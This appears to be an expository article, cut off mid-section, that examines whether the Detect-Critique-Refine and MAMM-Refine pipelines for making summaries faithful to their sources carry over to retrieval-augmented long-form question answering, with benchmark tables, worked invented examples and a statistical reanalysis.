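# Carrying a summarisation faithfulness recipe over to retrieval-augmented question answering

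## Faithfulness, retrieved evidence and refinement

Large language models often write from supplied material, such as a report to summarise or web pages that a search engine has fetched for a question. The result is fluent, but some of it usually has no basis in that material. One family of remedies leaves the model unchanged and corrects the finished text. A program looks for unsupported statements, a language model explains what is wrong with each, and a language model then edits them out. Researchers built and tuned the best-studied of these pipelines on summaries. The same method may not improve long answers written from search results, even though people describe both tasks in the same few words.

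### Supported and true

A text is faithful when the source it is based on supports every statement in it, and factual when every statement is true, whatever the source contains. People also call faithfulness to retrieved sources "grounding".

The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Maynez and colleagues counted any part of a summary as a hallucination if the article did not state it, even in other words, and a reader could not infer it from the article. What they called intrinsic hallucinations misuse the article's own material. For example, one system described Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, as a former mayor. Extrinsic hallucinations add material from outside the article, which can be correct. A model summarising the same article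 correctly added that the election was in 2016, a date the article did not mention.

A summary can be true but unsupported by its source, or supported but false. An example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard-to-judge summaries, covers both cases. Suppose the source contains the sentence "water has a smell". A summary stating that water is odourless is true but unsupported, while one stating that water has a smell is supported but false. A checker that has only the source to go on should reject the true summary and pass the false one.

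How much this matters depends on how often unsupported statements turn out to be true. In 2020 they rarely were. Trained annotators working on 500 articles for Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Removing whatever the article did not support therefore mostly removed falsehoods. Unsupported statements are probably true more often now. Already in that study, the models with the most prior training had the highest share of correct additions. By 2024 Bao and colleagues saw a need for a separate label, "benign", for additions that are clearly absent from the source but that a reader would accept or welcome. A benign addition was the worst fault annotators found in about 21% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet summaries in their collection. Bao and colleagues had picked summaries on which automatic detectors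 disagreed, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary summaries.

Maynez and colleagues did not consider a benign addition a fault if it was true and improved the summary, and they noted that the field had no consensus. *MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant refinement work here, is stricter and defines faithfulness solely as whether the input supports the output. The stricter definition has a practical advantage because a checker needs only the source, whereas judging factuality requires knowledge of the world.

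The terms can be misleading, though. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", so for them factuality and faithfulness are the same thing. The prompts in MAMM-Refine also use the word this way, with "factually consistent with the document" meaning that the document supports the sentence.

### Condensing a document, answering a question

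Summarisation means shortening a single document while keeping its information, and the writer's main job is to leave things out. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the convention for judging summaries with an invented article on a company's quarterly earnings. Whoever judges the summary must treat the article as a complete and authoritative account of events and may not override it with outside knowledge, even if the company misreported its revenue.

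Long-form question answering starts from a question rather than a document to summarise. *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for evaluating such answers, defines the task as generating "in-depth, paragraph-level responses to open-ended questions". Much of the research takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One such question, which Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) put to experts in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, was why people go bald on the top of the head and not at the sides. A model can answer from memory, or it can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step first fetches passages for the question and the model then writes from both the question and the passages.

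Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, a survey of remedies, that retrieved passages may be outdated, irrelevant or impossible to verify. These faults can carry over into the answer, and the model adds others. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested four current open models on five sets of questions. Between 2% and 40% of the sentences that the models composed themselves, rather than copied from the passages, lacked support, depending on the model and the question set.

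Uneven passages are an obvious difference from summarisation, but a less obvious one seems more important for editing. In summarisation, the document determines both what the summary may contain and what it should contain. In question answering, the passages determine what the answer may contain, but the question determines what it should contain, so a good answer may need information that the passages lack.

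Liu and colleagues show that whether an answer counts as correct can depend on the standard used to judge it. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and someone asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who studies question answering without a fixed source might call it correct. RAG falls between these two settings because the model has a source, but the user also wants to know something about the world.

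### One unsupported sentence in each

Two invented examples make the difference concrete. A newspaper article reports that inspectors closed the Marrow Bridge on 3 March after finding cracks in two of its hangers, the steel ropes that hold up the roadway. The council estimates the repair at £2 million and expects to reopen the bridge in the autumn. A model summarises:

> The Marrow Bridge closed in March because of cracks in two hangers. The council estimates that the repair will cost £2 million and expects to reopen the bridge in September.

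The council may well have September in mind, but the article gives only a season, so the last sentence is unsupported.

Now someone asks: "Why do the hangers on suspension bridges crack, and how do engineers catch it early?" The search returns a passage on metal fatigue, a passage on corrosion in salt air, and a history of a famous bridge that is of no use. The model answers:

Traffic and wind load each hanger repeatedly, and small flaws in the steel grow into cracks. Salt air makes this worse by corroding the metal. Engineers catch the damage early with acoustic sensors that detect wires breaking.

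Bridge operators do use such sensors. None of the three passages contains anything about them.

A typical checker is MiniCheck, a small language model that its developers trained for this one job and described in *MiniCheck* (2024). Its input is one document and one sentence. Its output is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the document supports the sentence, and by default anything above 0.5 counts as supported. With several documents, the checker scores the sentence against each and keeps the highest score. The question is not part of the input. For the bridge answer the scores might look like this (the numbers are as invented as the bridge):

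| Sentence in the answer | Fatigue passage | Corrosion passage | History passage | Highest | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated loading makes flaws grow | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.97 | supported |
| Salt air makes it worse | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.94 | supported |
| Acoustic sensors catch it early | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | unsupported |

The summary would also produce two high scores and one low one, so the checker would not distinguish between the two texts.

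The two cases differ for an editor. In the summary, the editor can change "in September" to "in the autumn" because the article contains the correct wording, and the reader loses nothing. For the sentence in the answer, the retrieved passages contain no correct wording. Deleting it makes the answer faithful but leaves half the question unanswered, while keeping it preserves something true and useful that the passages do not support. The editor could also write that the sources do not cover detection, or run another search, but a pipeline instructed only to remove errors does neither.

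The two examples are deliberately one-sided, since both kinds of error occur in both tasks. Summaries also pick up outside facts, like the 2016 election date, and answers also garble passages in ways that the passage itself can correct. The tasks differ in what is lost when the error is deleted. Readers won't miss a stray date cut from a summary, but cutting the sentence about sensors from an answer removes something the user asked for.

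A single "unsupported" label hides whether the passages refute a claim or merely fail to support it. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates refuted claims from ungrounded ones, which may still be true. MiniCheck gives both the same label because its developers merged the "contradiction" and "neutral" classes in their training data. Conventions for checking answers also differ in what they count as supported. In *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering systems in companies, the checking prompt gives half credit to partly supported claims and counts common knowledge as supported even if no retrieved passage contains it. The detection prompt of Wan and colleagues makes no exception for common knowledge and requires the document to state or imply the sentence.

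### Refinement and its measures

Refinement means revising an existing text, here to remove unsupported statements. The standard for success comes from *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the three-step pipeline Detect, Critique, Refine (DCR). The revised text must score higher than the original for consistency with the document, and it must keep the original's style, structure and most of its content. The paper gives priority to the score when these conditions conflict. MAMM-Refine, the recipe of Wan and colleagues, keeps the three DCR steps and assigns several models to them.

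The detector is the model that labels each sentence as supported or unsupported; MiniCheck can fill this role. The critique is a short note on a sentence the detector has flagged. It names the faulty words, explains the fault and suggests a fix. For the Marrow Bridge, it might explain that the article gives a season but no month, identify "in September" as the error and suggest "in the autumn" instead. For the sensor sentence, a model can identify and explain the error just as easily, but the passages contain nothing it could use to suggest a fix.

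Two scores measure the outcome. The MiniCheck score is the average support for a text's sentences. For the bridge answer it is 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 100. Deleting the last sentence raises it to about 96, although the reader then learns less. The Likert score is a rating from 1 to 5 that a language model gives after reading the source, the text and a rubric. In the rubric of Wadhwa and colleagues, the model first lists errors of seven kinds, including outside information, contradiction and presenting an opinion as fact. A 5 means the text is completely consistent, a 4 means it has slight slips that don't affect the main points, a 2 means nearly half of it is inconsistent, and a 1 means all of it is. The September slip would probably earn a 4. Neither score measures whether a text answers a question.

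Pham and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model to raise a score of this sort, the share of its sentences that a MiniCheck-type checker accepts. The share rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, mostly copied. Refinement is different from training, and an editing prompt that asks for minimal changes partly limits how much the text changes, but the score itself sets no such limit.

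Plain accuracy is a misleading measure for detectors, because most sentences that models write are supported. If 90 sentences in 100 are supported, a detector that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no unsupported sentences. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on supported sentences with the accuracy on unsupported ones. The same detector gets 100% on the supported sentences and 0% on the others, which averages to 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

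### What transfer would require

Wan and colleagues treat applying a summarisation faithfulness pipeline to question answering as a small step. They write that judging an answer against its supporting context (the passages that come with it) "has the same setup as summarization", and cite Xu and colleagues for the point. Xu and colleagues were more guarded, and called the evaluation of answers "related to" faithfulness in summarisation.

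Checking a summary and checking a retrieval-augmented answer both come down to checking a statement against documents, which *MiniCheck* calls a shared primitive operation, and the same code runs on either. But *MiniCheck* also assumes that a single document is enough to verify each claim. This assumption is harmless when there is only one document. An answer, however, may combine facts from different passages, and a detector that scores each passage separately can then reject a sentence that the passages together support. The steps that rely on the detector can therefore work only if its accuracy on summaries carries over to such sentences.

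What the pipeline needs also depends on its goal. A competent detector and an editor that follows instructions are enough to raise the share of remaining sentences that have support, since the editor can simply delete unsupported ones. If the goal is a better answer, the passages must also contain the information needed for a repair, or the editor must have a way to handle cases where they don't. Evaluators then also need a separate way to check whether the revised text still answers the question.

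## The summarisation recipe: detect, critique, refine

The simplest way to correct a summary is to give a language model the document and the summary and tell it to fix whatever the document does not support. Wadhwa and colleagues call this direct refinement. In a single pass, the model has to find the errors, work out what is wrong with them and rewrite the text. DCR splits this work into three steps, and a different model can do each.

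### The three steps

A program splits the summary into sentences, and the detector labels each one as supported or unsupported by the document. If it labels every sentence as supported, the summary stays as it is. Otherwise the critic, a language model, critiques each flagged sentence separately, given the document and the whole summary. The editor, also a language model, then receives the document, the summary and all the critiques, and revises the summary once.

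Given a document D and a text r with sentences s₁ to sₙ, the detector returns detect(sᵢ, r, D) = 1 for each sentence in which it finds an error. For each of these sentences, the critic writes fᵢ = critique(sᵢ, r, D). The editor then produces the revised text, refine(F, r, D), where F is the set of all the critiques. It works from the whole set at once so that it can fit each change into its context and return a coherent text.

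The editor's instructions are to remove the errors named in the feedback and to "make the minimum number of changes". The prompt for direct refinement contains a similar line, so asking for minimal changes does not explain why DCR does better.

The critic's prompt assumes the detector's label is correct and offers no way to reply that the sentence is fine. This simplifies the critic's task but lets the detector's false alarms through to the editor. Wadhwa and colleagues used MiniCheck as the detector and compared its labels with human ones on summaries of interviews. It caught 64% of the unsupported sentences, and only 54% of the sentences it flagged were unsupported. Nearly half the critiques would therefore have dealt with sentences that people had accepted, while about a third of the real errors never reached the critic.

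### Summaries with human labels

The human labels come from *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), which uses 100 transcripts of 800 to 1,200 words each: 50 broadcast interviews from the MediaSum dataset and 50 city council meetings from the MeetingBank dataset. A language model proposed three topics for each transcript. GPT-3.5-Turbo and four smaller open models then each wrote a summary on every topic, with an instruction to stay under 50 words, producing about 1,500 summaries in total. Professional linguists labelled every summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the transcript and wrote a short explanation for each inconsistent one. These explanations make TofuEval useful for refinement, because a model's critique can be compared with a person's.

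Labelling was difficult even for linguists. When two of them judged the same sentences, their agreement was 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for meetings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tang and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to annotators marking sentences as inconsistent because the summary was incomplete or off topic. They used the written explanations to find and remove these labels, and also told annotators not to count common knowledge as an error.

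About a quarter of the topics were marginal, meaning that the transcript hardly discussed them. These topics are TofuEval's closest equivalent to a question that the retrieved passages do not answer. On main topics, 14% of the summary sentences about meetings and 18% of those about interviews were unsupported. On marginal topics, 28% were unsupported for both meetings and interviews. The extra errors were largely information from outside the transcript, and Tang and colleagues think the models fell back on their own knowledge when the transcript contained little about the topic. GPT-3.5-Turbo added outside information much less often. It tended to write about something else in the transcript, and occasionally stated that the document did not discuss the topic.

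Errors that add outside information seem easier to detect. When GPT-4 labelled sentences about meetings, its balanced accuracy was 90.3% on marginal topics and only 67.5% on main ones. This is mildly encouraging for question answering, where outside information is probably a common fault, though it doesn't help with correcting the errors.

### What DCR gained over direct refinement

Wadhwa and colleagues tested DCR on the interview half of TofuEval and on UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. From UltraChat they kept only prompts that contained a text and a phrase such as "summarize the following". Llama 2 7B, a small open model, wrote the UltraChat summaries. These averaged 227 words, compared with 52 for the interview summaries.

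The table shows the results with GPT-4 as both critic and editor. AlignScore is a trained model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the document supports the text. GPT-4 gave the Likert scores.

| Method | Interviews, AlignScore | Interviews, Likert | UltraChat, AlignScore | UltraChat, Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 0.76 | about 4.5 | 0.70 | about 4.5 |
| Direct refinement | 0.78 | 4.69 | 0.71 | 4.59 |
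| Detect, then edit | 0.87 | 4.94 | 0.74 | 4.81 |
| Critique every sentence, then edit | 0.86 | 4.95 | 0.79 | 4.79 |
| DCR | 0.86 | 4.97 | 0.76 | 4.74 |

DCR did better than direct refinement throughout, but so did both two-step versions. On UltraChat, critiquing every sentence scored higher than DCR on both measures. It is hard to argue from these scores that a model as strong as GPT-4 needs all three steps.

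The detector had more effect on how many summaries the editor changed. When the critic commented on every sentence, GPT-4 left only 8% of the interview summaries unchanged. With DCR, it left 51% unchanged. About 57% of the summaries had counted as correct from the start, so DCR edited roughly the right number, though it didn't always choose the ones that needed editing.

The benefit of the critique step is clear on another measure, the share of summaries in which MiniCheck finds no error. On UltraChat, DCR raised this share by 23 points, while detection followed by an edit without critiques raised it by 6. Both methods also used MiniCheck as the detector, so part of this gain may come from edits that pass MiniCheck without making the summary more faithful.

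Splitting the work helped weaker models more. Wadhwa and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to write critiques by imitating GPT-4. When the training data also included sound sentences, the critic almost always answered "no error", and it correctly named the error noted by the linguists only 1% of the time. A critic trained only on flagged sentences named it 58% of the time, and its critiques led to better revisions than those from several general-purpose critics.

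Most of the suggested repairs replaced or added wording. In a sample of 50 critiques by GPT-4, only a tenth proposed only a deletion. Editing lengthened the interview summaries from 53 words to 60 on average. The editor was told to make minimal changes, but it still cut the longer UltraChat summaries by about a seventh, from 235 words to 202 on average.

Wadhwa and colleagues define their task broadly enough to include answering questions from a document, but both of their datasets consist of summaries. They regard these datasets as representative of wider uses. Among the limitations, they note that the models they trained had learned from documents and instructions much like those in the test, and that it "remains to be seen" how the work extends to "general document-grounded tasks".

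### Two models and a debate

Wan and colleagues asked which of the three steps would improve if several model instances worked on it together. They used the versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet available on 12 October 2024, so the scores below come from models that are now more than two years old. For each step, they compared a single instance, two instances of the same model, and one instance of each model. They used TofuEval and randomly drew one of the five summaries for each transcript and topic. From each half of the collection, they used 10 transcripts for tuning and 40 for testing.

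The instances debate, using a procedure that Wan and colleagues adapted from work on short reasoning questions. Each instance first answers alone and gives a reason. In the next round, it reads the other's answer and reason and may change its own. The debate ends when both agree or after ten rounds. Debate suits detection well because there are only two possible answers and a program can easily tell whether the instances agree.

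| Detector | Interviews, balanced accuracy | Meetings, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two instances of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two instances of Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o with Claude | 74.3 | 80.2 |

Adding a second instance of the same model barely helped. The mixed pair did best on both halves, but it beat Claude alone by only 1.6 points on interviews and 2.5 on meetings. If about a fifth of the 324 sentences in the interview test were unsupported, as in TofuEval's interviews overall, each unsupported sentence is worth about 0.8 points of balanced accuracy, so the 1.6-point lead amounts to catching about two more of them.

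The results by round also suggest that we should expect only modest gains from debate. Of 813 sentences, the two agents agreed on 751 before any debate. They settled another 50 after one exchange, but their balanced accuracy on those was 52.7%, barely better than guessing. On the other 12, which took longer, they did no better than chance. Wan and colleagues suggest that in these cases neither agent could work out the answer, so neither had good reasoning to convince the other.

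The paired models also need to be about equally good. When Wan and colleagues paired GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the pair scored slightly lower on interviews than GPT-4o alone (71.1 against 72.1). In 82% of their disagreements, the small model switched to GPT-4o's answer, so the pairing added nothing. In the rest, GPT-4o switched to a wrong answer from the small model.

### Choosing a draft or rewriting it

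Critiques and revisions are harder to debate than yes-or-no labels, because two instances can write different texts that are both good, and a program cannot easily tell when they have converged. Wan and colleagues tried two procedures. In GENERATE, each instance reads the other's draft and rewrites its own in every round. This still produces two texts, so the reported score is the average of their scores. In RERANK, each instance writes a draft, and the instances then debate only which draft is best. They answer with item numbers, so the debate has few possible outcomes, as in detection.

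To test whether models could make such choices, Wan and colleagues took cases in which the linguists had accepted only one of the five summaries and mixed that summary with faulty ones. In the smallest sets, GPT-4o and Claude together picked the faithful summary 92.3% of the time for interviews and 81.3% for meetings. In the largest sets, they did so 45.5% and 62.5% of the time. There were probably very few test cases, since the 92.3% for interviews and the 53.8% the pair scored on mid-sized interview sets match 12 and 7 correct choices out of 13. Still, the recipe only requires a choice between two drafts, which is at the easy end of the range.

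Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each critique described the same error as the linguist's explanation. A single explanation is a fair standard because, when two linguists had flagged the same sentence, their explanations agreed more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o's decisions are less reliable. On 50 examples, they scored 0.61 out of 1 for agreement with human annotators, so differences of a point or two between critics mean little.

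With the human labels, two instances of Claude with RERANK described the right error in 99.2% of cases. With the best detector's labels, the highest score was 69.5%, from two instances of GPT-4o with RERANK. Almost all of the difference comes from detection. In 29.3% of cases the output described no error, mainly because the detector had judged the sentence faithful and the critic never saw it. Better critics cannot recover these cases, and a better detector would help far more than the debate over critiques did. A separate critique step is still worth having, because the short reasons detectors gave with their labels matched the linguists in at most 57% of cases.

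RERANK worked better than GENERATE for critiques. With predicted labels, GENERATE scored between 62.1% and 67.5%, while all three RERANK pairings scored above 68%. More rounds of rewriting made the critiques worse.

The results for revision are less consistent. With critiques from two instances of Claude, a single GPT-4o editor raised the average MiniCheck score of the interview and meeting summaries from 78.3 to 84.6. Two instances of GPT-4o reached 84.9 with RERANK and 85.2 with GENERATE, a difference that was not significant. The other pairings scored lower with GENERATE than with RERANK. Two instances of Claude scored 79.1 with GENERATE and 82.5 with RERANK, and the mixed pair scored 81.4 with GENERATE and 83.4 with RERANK.

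This is likely because choosing leaves a good draft unchanged, while each rewrite gives the model another chance to add something the document does not support. RERANK also takes less computation, because the instances debate only when they prefer different drafts. But one GPT-4o editor already scored 84.6, and even the best pairing improved on that very little. Wan and colleagues suggest that a strong editor with good critiques is enough on its own. They also noticed that two instances of the same model write similar drafts, which leaves little to choose between.

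In the final recipe, GPT-4o and Claude debate the label of each sentence. Two instances of Claude then critique the flagged sentences and choose between the critiques. Finally, two instances of GPT-4o revise the text and choose between the revisions. Wan and colleagues preferred Claude's critiques because they led to higher faithfulness scores on the tuning documents, although GPT-4o's critiques had matched slightly more errors with predicted labels.

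### One faulty sentence

An invented example shows how this works. At a council meeting, one member proposes opening the central library on Sundays, another worries about staffing, and the chair asks officials to come back in May with a cost estimate. A model summarises the meeting on the topic "library opening hours":

> Council members discussed longer hours at the central library. The council approved Sunday opening from May. One member raised concerns about staffing.

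Both detectors accept the first and last sentences. GPT-4o also accepts the middle one because a member supported Sunday opening and the transcript mentions May. Claude rejects it because the council took no vote. Each model then receives the other's reason, GPT-4o changes its answer, and the debate ends by flagging the sentence. If Claude had changed its answer instead, the error would have stayed in the summary.

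Two instances of Claude now each write a critique. The first objects only to "from May" and suggests deleting it. The second says "approved Sunday opening from May" is wrong because the chair only asked for a cost estimate, and suggests replacing it with "asked officials for a cost estimate for Sunday opening by May". Both instances choose the second critique.

Two instances of GPT-4o then edit the summary. One changes the middle sentence and nothing else, while the other also drops the sentence about staffing. The published instruction for choosing between revisions is to pick the summary with the fewest factual inconsistencies. Neither revision has any, so the instruction gives no reason to prefer the one that kept more. Suppose the instances happen to choose it:

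> Council members discussed longer hours at the central library. The council asked officials for a cost estimate for Sunday opening by May. One member raised concerns about staffing.

### Summaries before and after

Wan and colleagues ran the recipe on the interviews, the meetings and UltraChat before trying it on long-form answers. The table gives average MiniCheck scores. The two-step rows use the same models for each step as the full recipe, except that a single GPT-4o does the editing when there is detection but no critique.

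| Method | MediaSum (interviews) | MeetingBank (meetings) | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Direct refinement by GPT-4o | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Detect, then edit | 77.8 | 81.1 | 78.3 |
| Critique, then edit | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| MAMM-Refine | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

The full recipe scored highest on all three. Likert scores also rose, from 4.1 to 4.4 on MediaSum, from 3.6 to 3.9 on MeetingBank, and from 3.8 to 4.3 on UltraChat.

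Direct refinement lowered the MeetingBank score from 82.1 to 76.9, even though GPT-4o was told to remove inconsistencies and to copy the summary unchanged if it had none. The Likert score stayed at 3.6, so only one of the two measures shows a decline. At the least, instructing a model to make a text more faithful does not reliably work, even when the model is strong and the text is a summary.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the critiques. On MeetingBank, detection followed by an edit left the summaries slightly below their original score, while critiques followed by an edit brought them to 86.7. Adding the detector to the critiques raised the score by 0.7 points on each dataset, but the Likert scores were the same or 0.1 lower with it. Similarly, Wadhwa and colleagues found that with GPT-4, critiquing every sentence scored about as well as DCR. The detector may still be worth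 including because it keeps the editor away from sound text, which neither score measures.

The interview and meeting results are probably slightly inflated. Their final scores are identical to those in the comparison of editors, so both must come from the same test summaries. Wan and colleagues tuned their methods on separate documents, but the tables they use to justify each choice contain test results.

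UltraChat is the fairer test, since it played no part in choosing the setup. It also showed the smallest gain, at 3.9 points, against 8.0 on MediaSum and 5.3 on MeetingBank. Wan and colleagues mark the UltraChat gain as statistically significant on the Likert score but not on MiniCheck. If their UltraChat summaries resemble those of Wadhwa and colleagues, which were more than four times as long as the interview summaries, the dataset does extend the evidence to texts nearer in length to a full answer. The task is still summarisation, though, and the document came with the request rather than from a search step.

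Of the published prompts, only the one for detection could be used unchanged for question answering, since it mentions just a document and a sentence. The prompts for critiques and revisions begin "I summarized the following document on the topic", and the one for choosing between revisions repeats the original request for a summary of under 50 words. To use these prompts on an answer, someone has to replace the document with the retrieved passages and find a place for the question. The most natural place is where the topic was, although a topic only specifies what a summary should be about, while answering a question requires particular information. None of the prompts includes an instruction to check that the edited text still covers the topic.

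## The test on long-form answers

Wan and colleagues tried the recipe on 100 long-form answers, using the same models, steps and scores they had chosen for summaries. The paper gives no separate prompts for the answers, so it is unclear where in the prompts the question appeared. The answers come from data that OpenAI released with WebGPT, a 2021 system that browsed the web before writing. Most of the questions in that data come from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The recipe checked and repaired each answer against the evidence WebGPT had collected, so the result depends partly on how WebGPT gathered that evidence.

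### Evidence that the writer picked

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to use a text-only browser connected to the Bing search engine. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote from the current page. A program stored each quote with the page's title and web domain. Browsing continued until the model ended it or reached a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotes. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the quotes.

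The quotes are the supporting context in the test. An ordinary RAG system gives the writer whatever passages rank highest for a query, useful or not, but WebGPT kept only the extracts that the answering model had picked for the question. This selection would rarely let through an irrelevant passage, but it might also leave out evidence against the answer. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards models for cherry-picking references that human raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

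The browser also hid Reddit and Quora, and it blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or a reference answer. This stopped the model from copying existing answers, which an ordinary search would often return.

Nakano and colleagues print in full one randomly chosen answer to the question of why people decided that certain words were "bad". The model collected five quotes to answer it. The first sentence of the answer remarks that we have all been taught not to use certain words in public, which is not in any of the quotes. The second asks why some words fall into this category, which no source can support because it is a question. MiniCheck scores every sentence, so both could lower the answer's score, although neither is a mistake worth correcting.

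The people who rated WebGPT's answers would probably have accepted the opening remark. They were told to count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The recipe's detection prompt has no exception for common knowledge, so some of the material the recipe was meant to remove may have been fine by the original raters' standards.

The data otherwise suit the recipe well. Nakano and colleagues say that WebGPT's invented statements are typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, which an editor can often correct from the quotes. The writers were also much weaker than the editors. The released data contain 19,578 pairs of answers, mostly from GPT-3 models of various sizes and stages of training, while GPT-4o did the editing with critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

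### Most of the gain came from the plain pipeline

The table gives the results for the 100 answers. In the plain pipeline, a single GPT-4o does all three steps.

| Setup | MiniCheck | Likert |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 76.7 | 3.5 |
| Plain pipeline: GPT-4o at every step | 80.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude detects and critiques, GPT-4o edits | 80.9 | 4.0 |
| Two instances of GPT-4o at every step | 79.1 | 3.9 |
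| MAMM-Refine | 82.0 | 4.1 |

The recipe raised the MiniCheck score by 5.3 points, and the plain pipeline alone raised it by 3.4 points, or 64% of the recipe's gain. The next table shows the same comparison for the summaries. Each figure after the original score is a gain in MiniCheck points over the unedited texts.

| Dataset | Original score | Plain pipeline | Two GPT-4o instances | Claude, then GPT-4o | MAMM-Refine |
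|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSum (interviews) | 74.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| MeetingBank (meetings) | 82.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| UltraChat | 77.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Long-form answers | 76.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The plain pipeline achieves 60% of the recipe's gain on interviews, 85% on meetings and 74% on UltraChat. So on all four datasets, most of the improvement comes from detecting, critiquing and editing, and the extra models add less. The plain pipeline gained less on answers than on interviews and meetings but slightly more than on UltraChat, which is decent evidence that the three steps are useful outside summarisation.

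This result is not evidence that all three steps are necessary, because Wan and colleagues report neither direct refinement nor any two-step version for answers. On the summaries, critiquing every sentence and then editing came within a point of the full recipe, and the same might be true for answers. They also ran the pipelines on answers without any context, where the plain pipeline scored highest.

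### What 100 answers can resolve

Wan and colleagues tested the differences with a paired bootstrap. This method draws many random samples of texts from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the recipe's lead on each sample, and counts how often the lead disappears. In the published tables, a marked entry scored significantly lower than the recipe.

On interviews and meetings, the recipe significantly beat the original summaries on both scores. On UltraChat and the long-form answers, it significantly beat the originals only on the Likert score. On the long-form answers, it did not significantly beat the plain pipeline or any other three-step setup on either score. Its only significant lead over the plain pipeline on any of the four datasets was on UltraChat, where its Likert score was 4.3 against 4.1. The abstract's statement that collaboration between models "significantly boosts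 performance" on long-form answers therefore rests on one of the two scores and on a comparison with unedited answers.

The 5.3-point gain for MiniCheck on 100 long-form answers was not significant, but that does not mean the recipe failed. A gain of the same size on meetings was significant with 120 summaries, which suggests that the effect varied more between answers than between summaries. The paper does not report this variation, so the following figures assume a value for it.

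If the change in score has a standard deviation of 30 points across answers, the standard error of the average is 30/√100 = 3 points, and the 95% interval around the gain runs from −0.6 to 11.2. With a standard deviation of 25, the interval would run from 0.4 to 10.2 and just exclude zero. The result is therefore close to the threshold for significance, and a real improvement is still by far the most likely explanation.

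The recipe's 1.9-point lead over the plain pipeline is far less certain. The interval is −2.0 to 5.8 if the standard deviation is 20, a smaller value assumed here because two edited versions of an answer probably resemble each other more than either resembles the original. An 80% chance of detecting a true 1.9-point lead would require about 870 answers.

If every answer had five sentences, changing one sentence from unsupported to fully supported would raise that answer's score by 20 points. The recipe's whole gain would then equal about 27 repaired sentences out of 500, and its lead over the plain pipeline would equal nine or ten.

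The Likert gain of 0.6 is harder to attribute to chance. Even if individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the gain would be six times the standard error. The ratings themselves could still be unsound, because a GPT-4 model rated text that GPT-4o had edited.

### More copies, or different models

The two intermediate setups had opposite effects compared with the plain pipeline. Using two instances of GPT-4o at every step raised scores by 0.7 points on interviews and 0.4 on meetings, the datasets used for tuning, but lowered them by 0.6 on UltraChat and 1.0 on the long-form answers, which were not used for tuning. Giving detection and critiques to Claude lowered scores by 0.5 points on each tuned dataset and raised them by 0.8 on each of the others.

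The results are weak evidence that mixing models transfers to new tasks and copying a model does not. Wan and colleagues lean towards this conclusion and write that mixing gives "a stronger gain" on answers than extra instances, though extra instances lowered the score. No difference is larger than a point, and on the five-sentence assumption the two effects on answers amount to five and four sentences out of 500. With only two datasets of each kind, coincidence could easily produce the pattern.

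The comparison also has a confound. Unlike the plain pipeline, the mixed setup uses two models, but it also has Claude do the detecting and critiquing, and Claude was slightly better than GPT-4o at both on summaries. Working alone from human labels, Claude described the linguists' error in 98.5% of cases, against 95.1% for GPT-4o. There are no results for an all-Claude pipeline, so the benefit may come from a better critic rather than from combining two models.

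This setup is still the most interesting one for anyone who wants to use the method because, with no debate and no choosing between drafts, it delivered 4.2 of the recipe's 5.3 points on answers.

Adding a third model did not change much either. When Wan and colleagues added Gemini 1.5 Flash to the detection debate on summaries, the recipe's average score fell from 84.9 to 84.7. A third model did help when every model took part in every step, raising the score from 83.5 to 84.2, but this was still below the two-model recipe's score.

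### Why a second model might help

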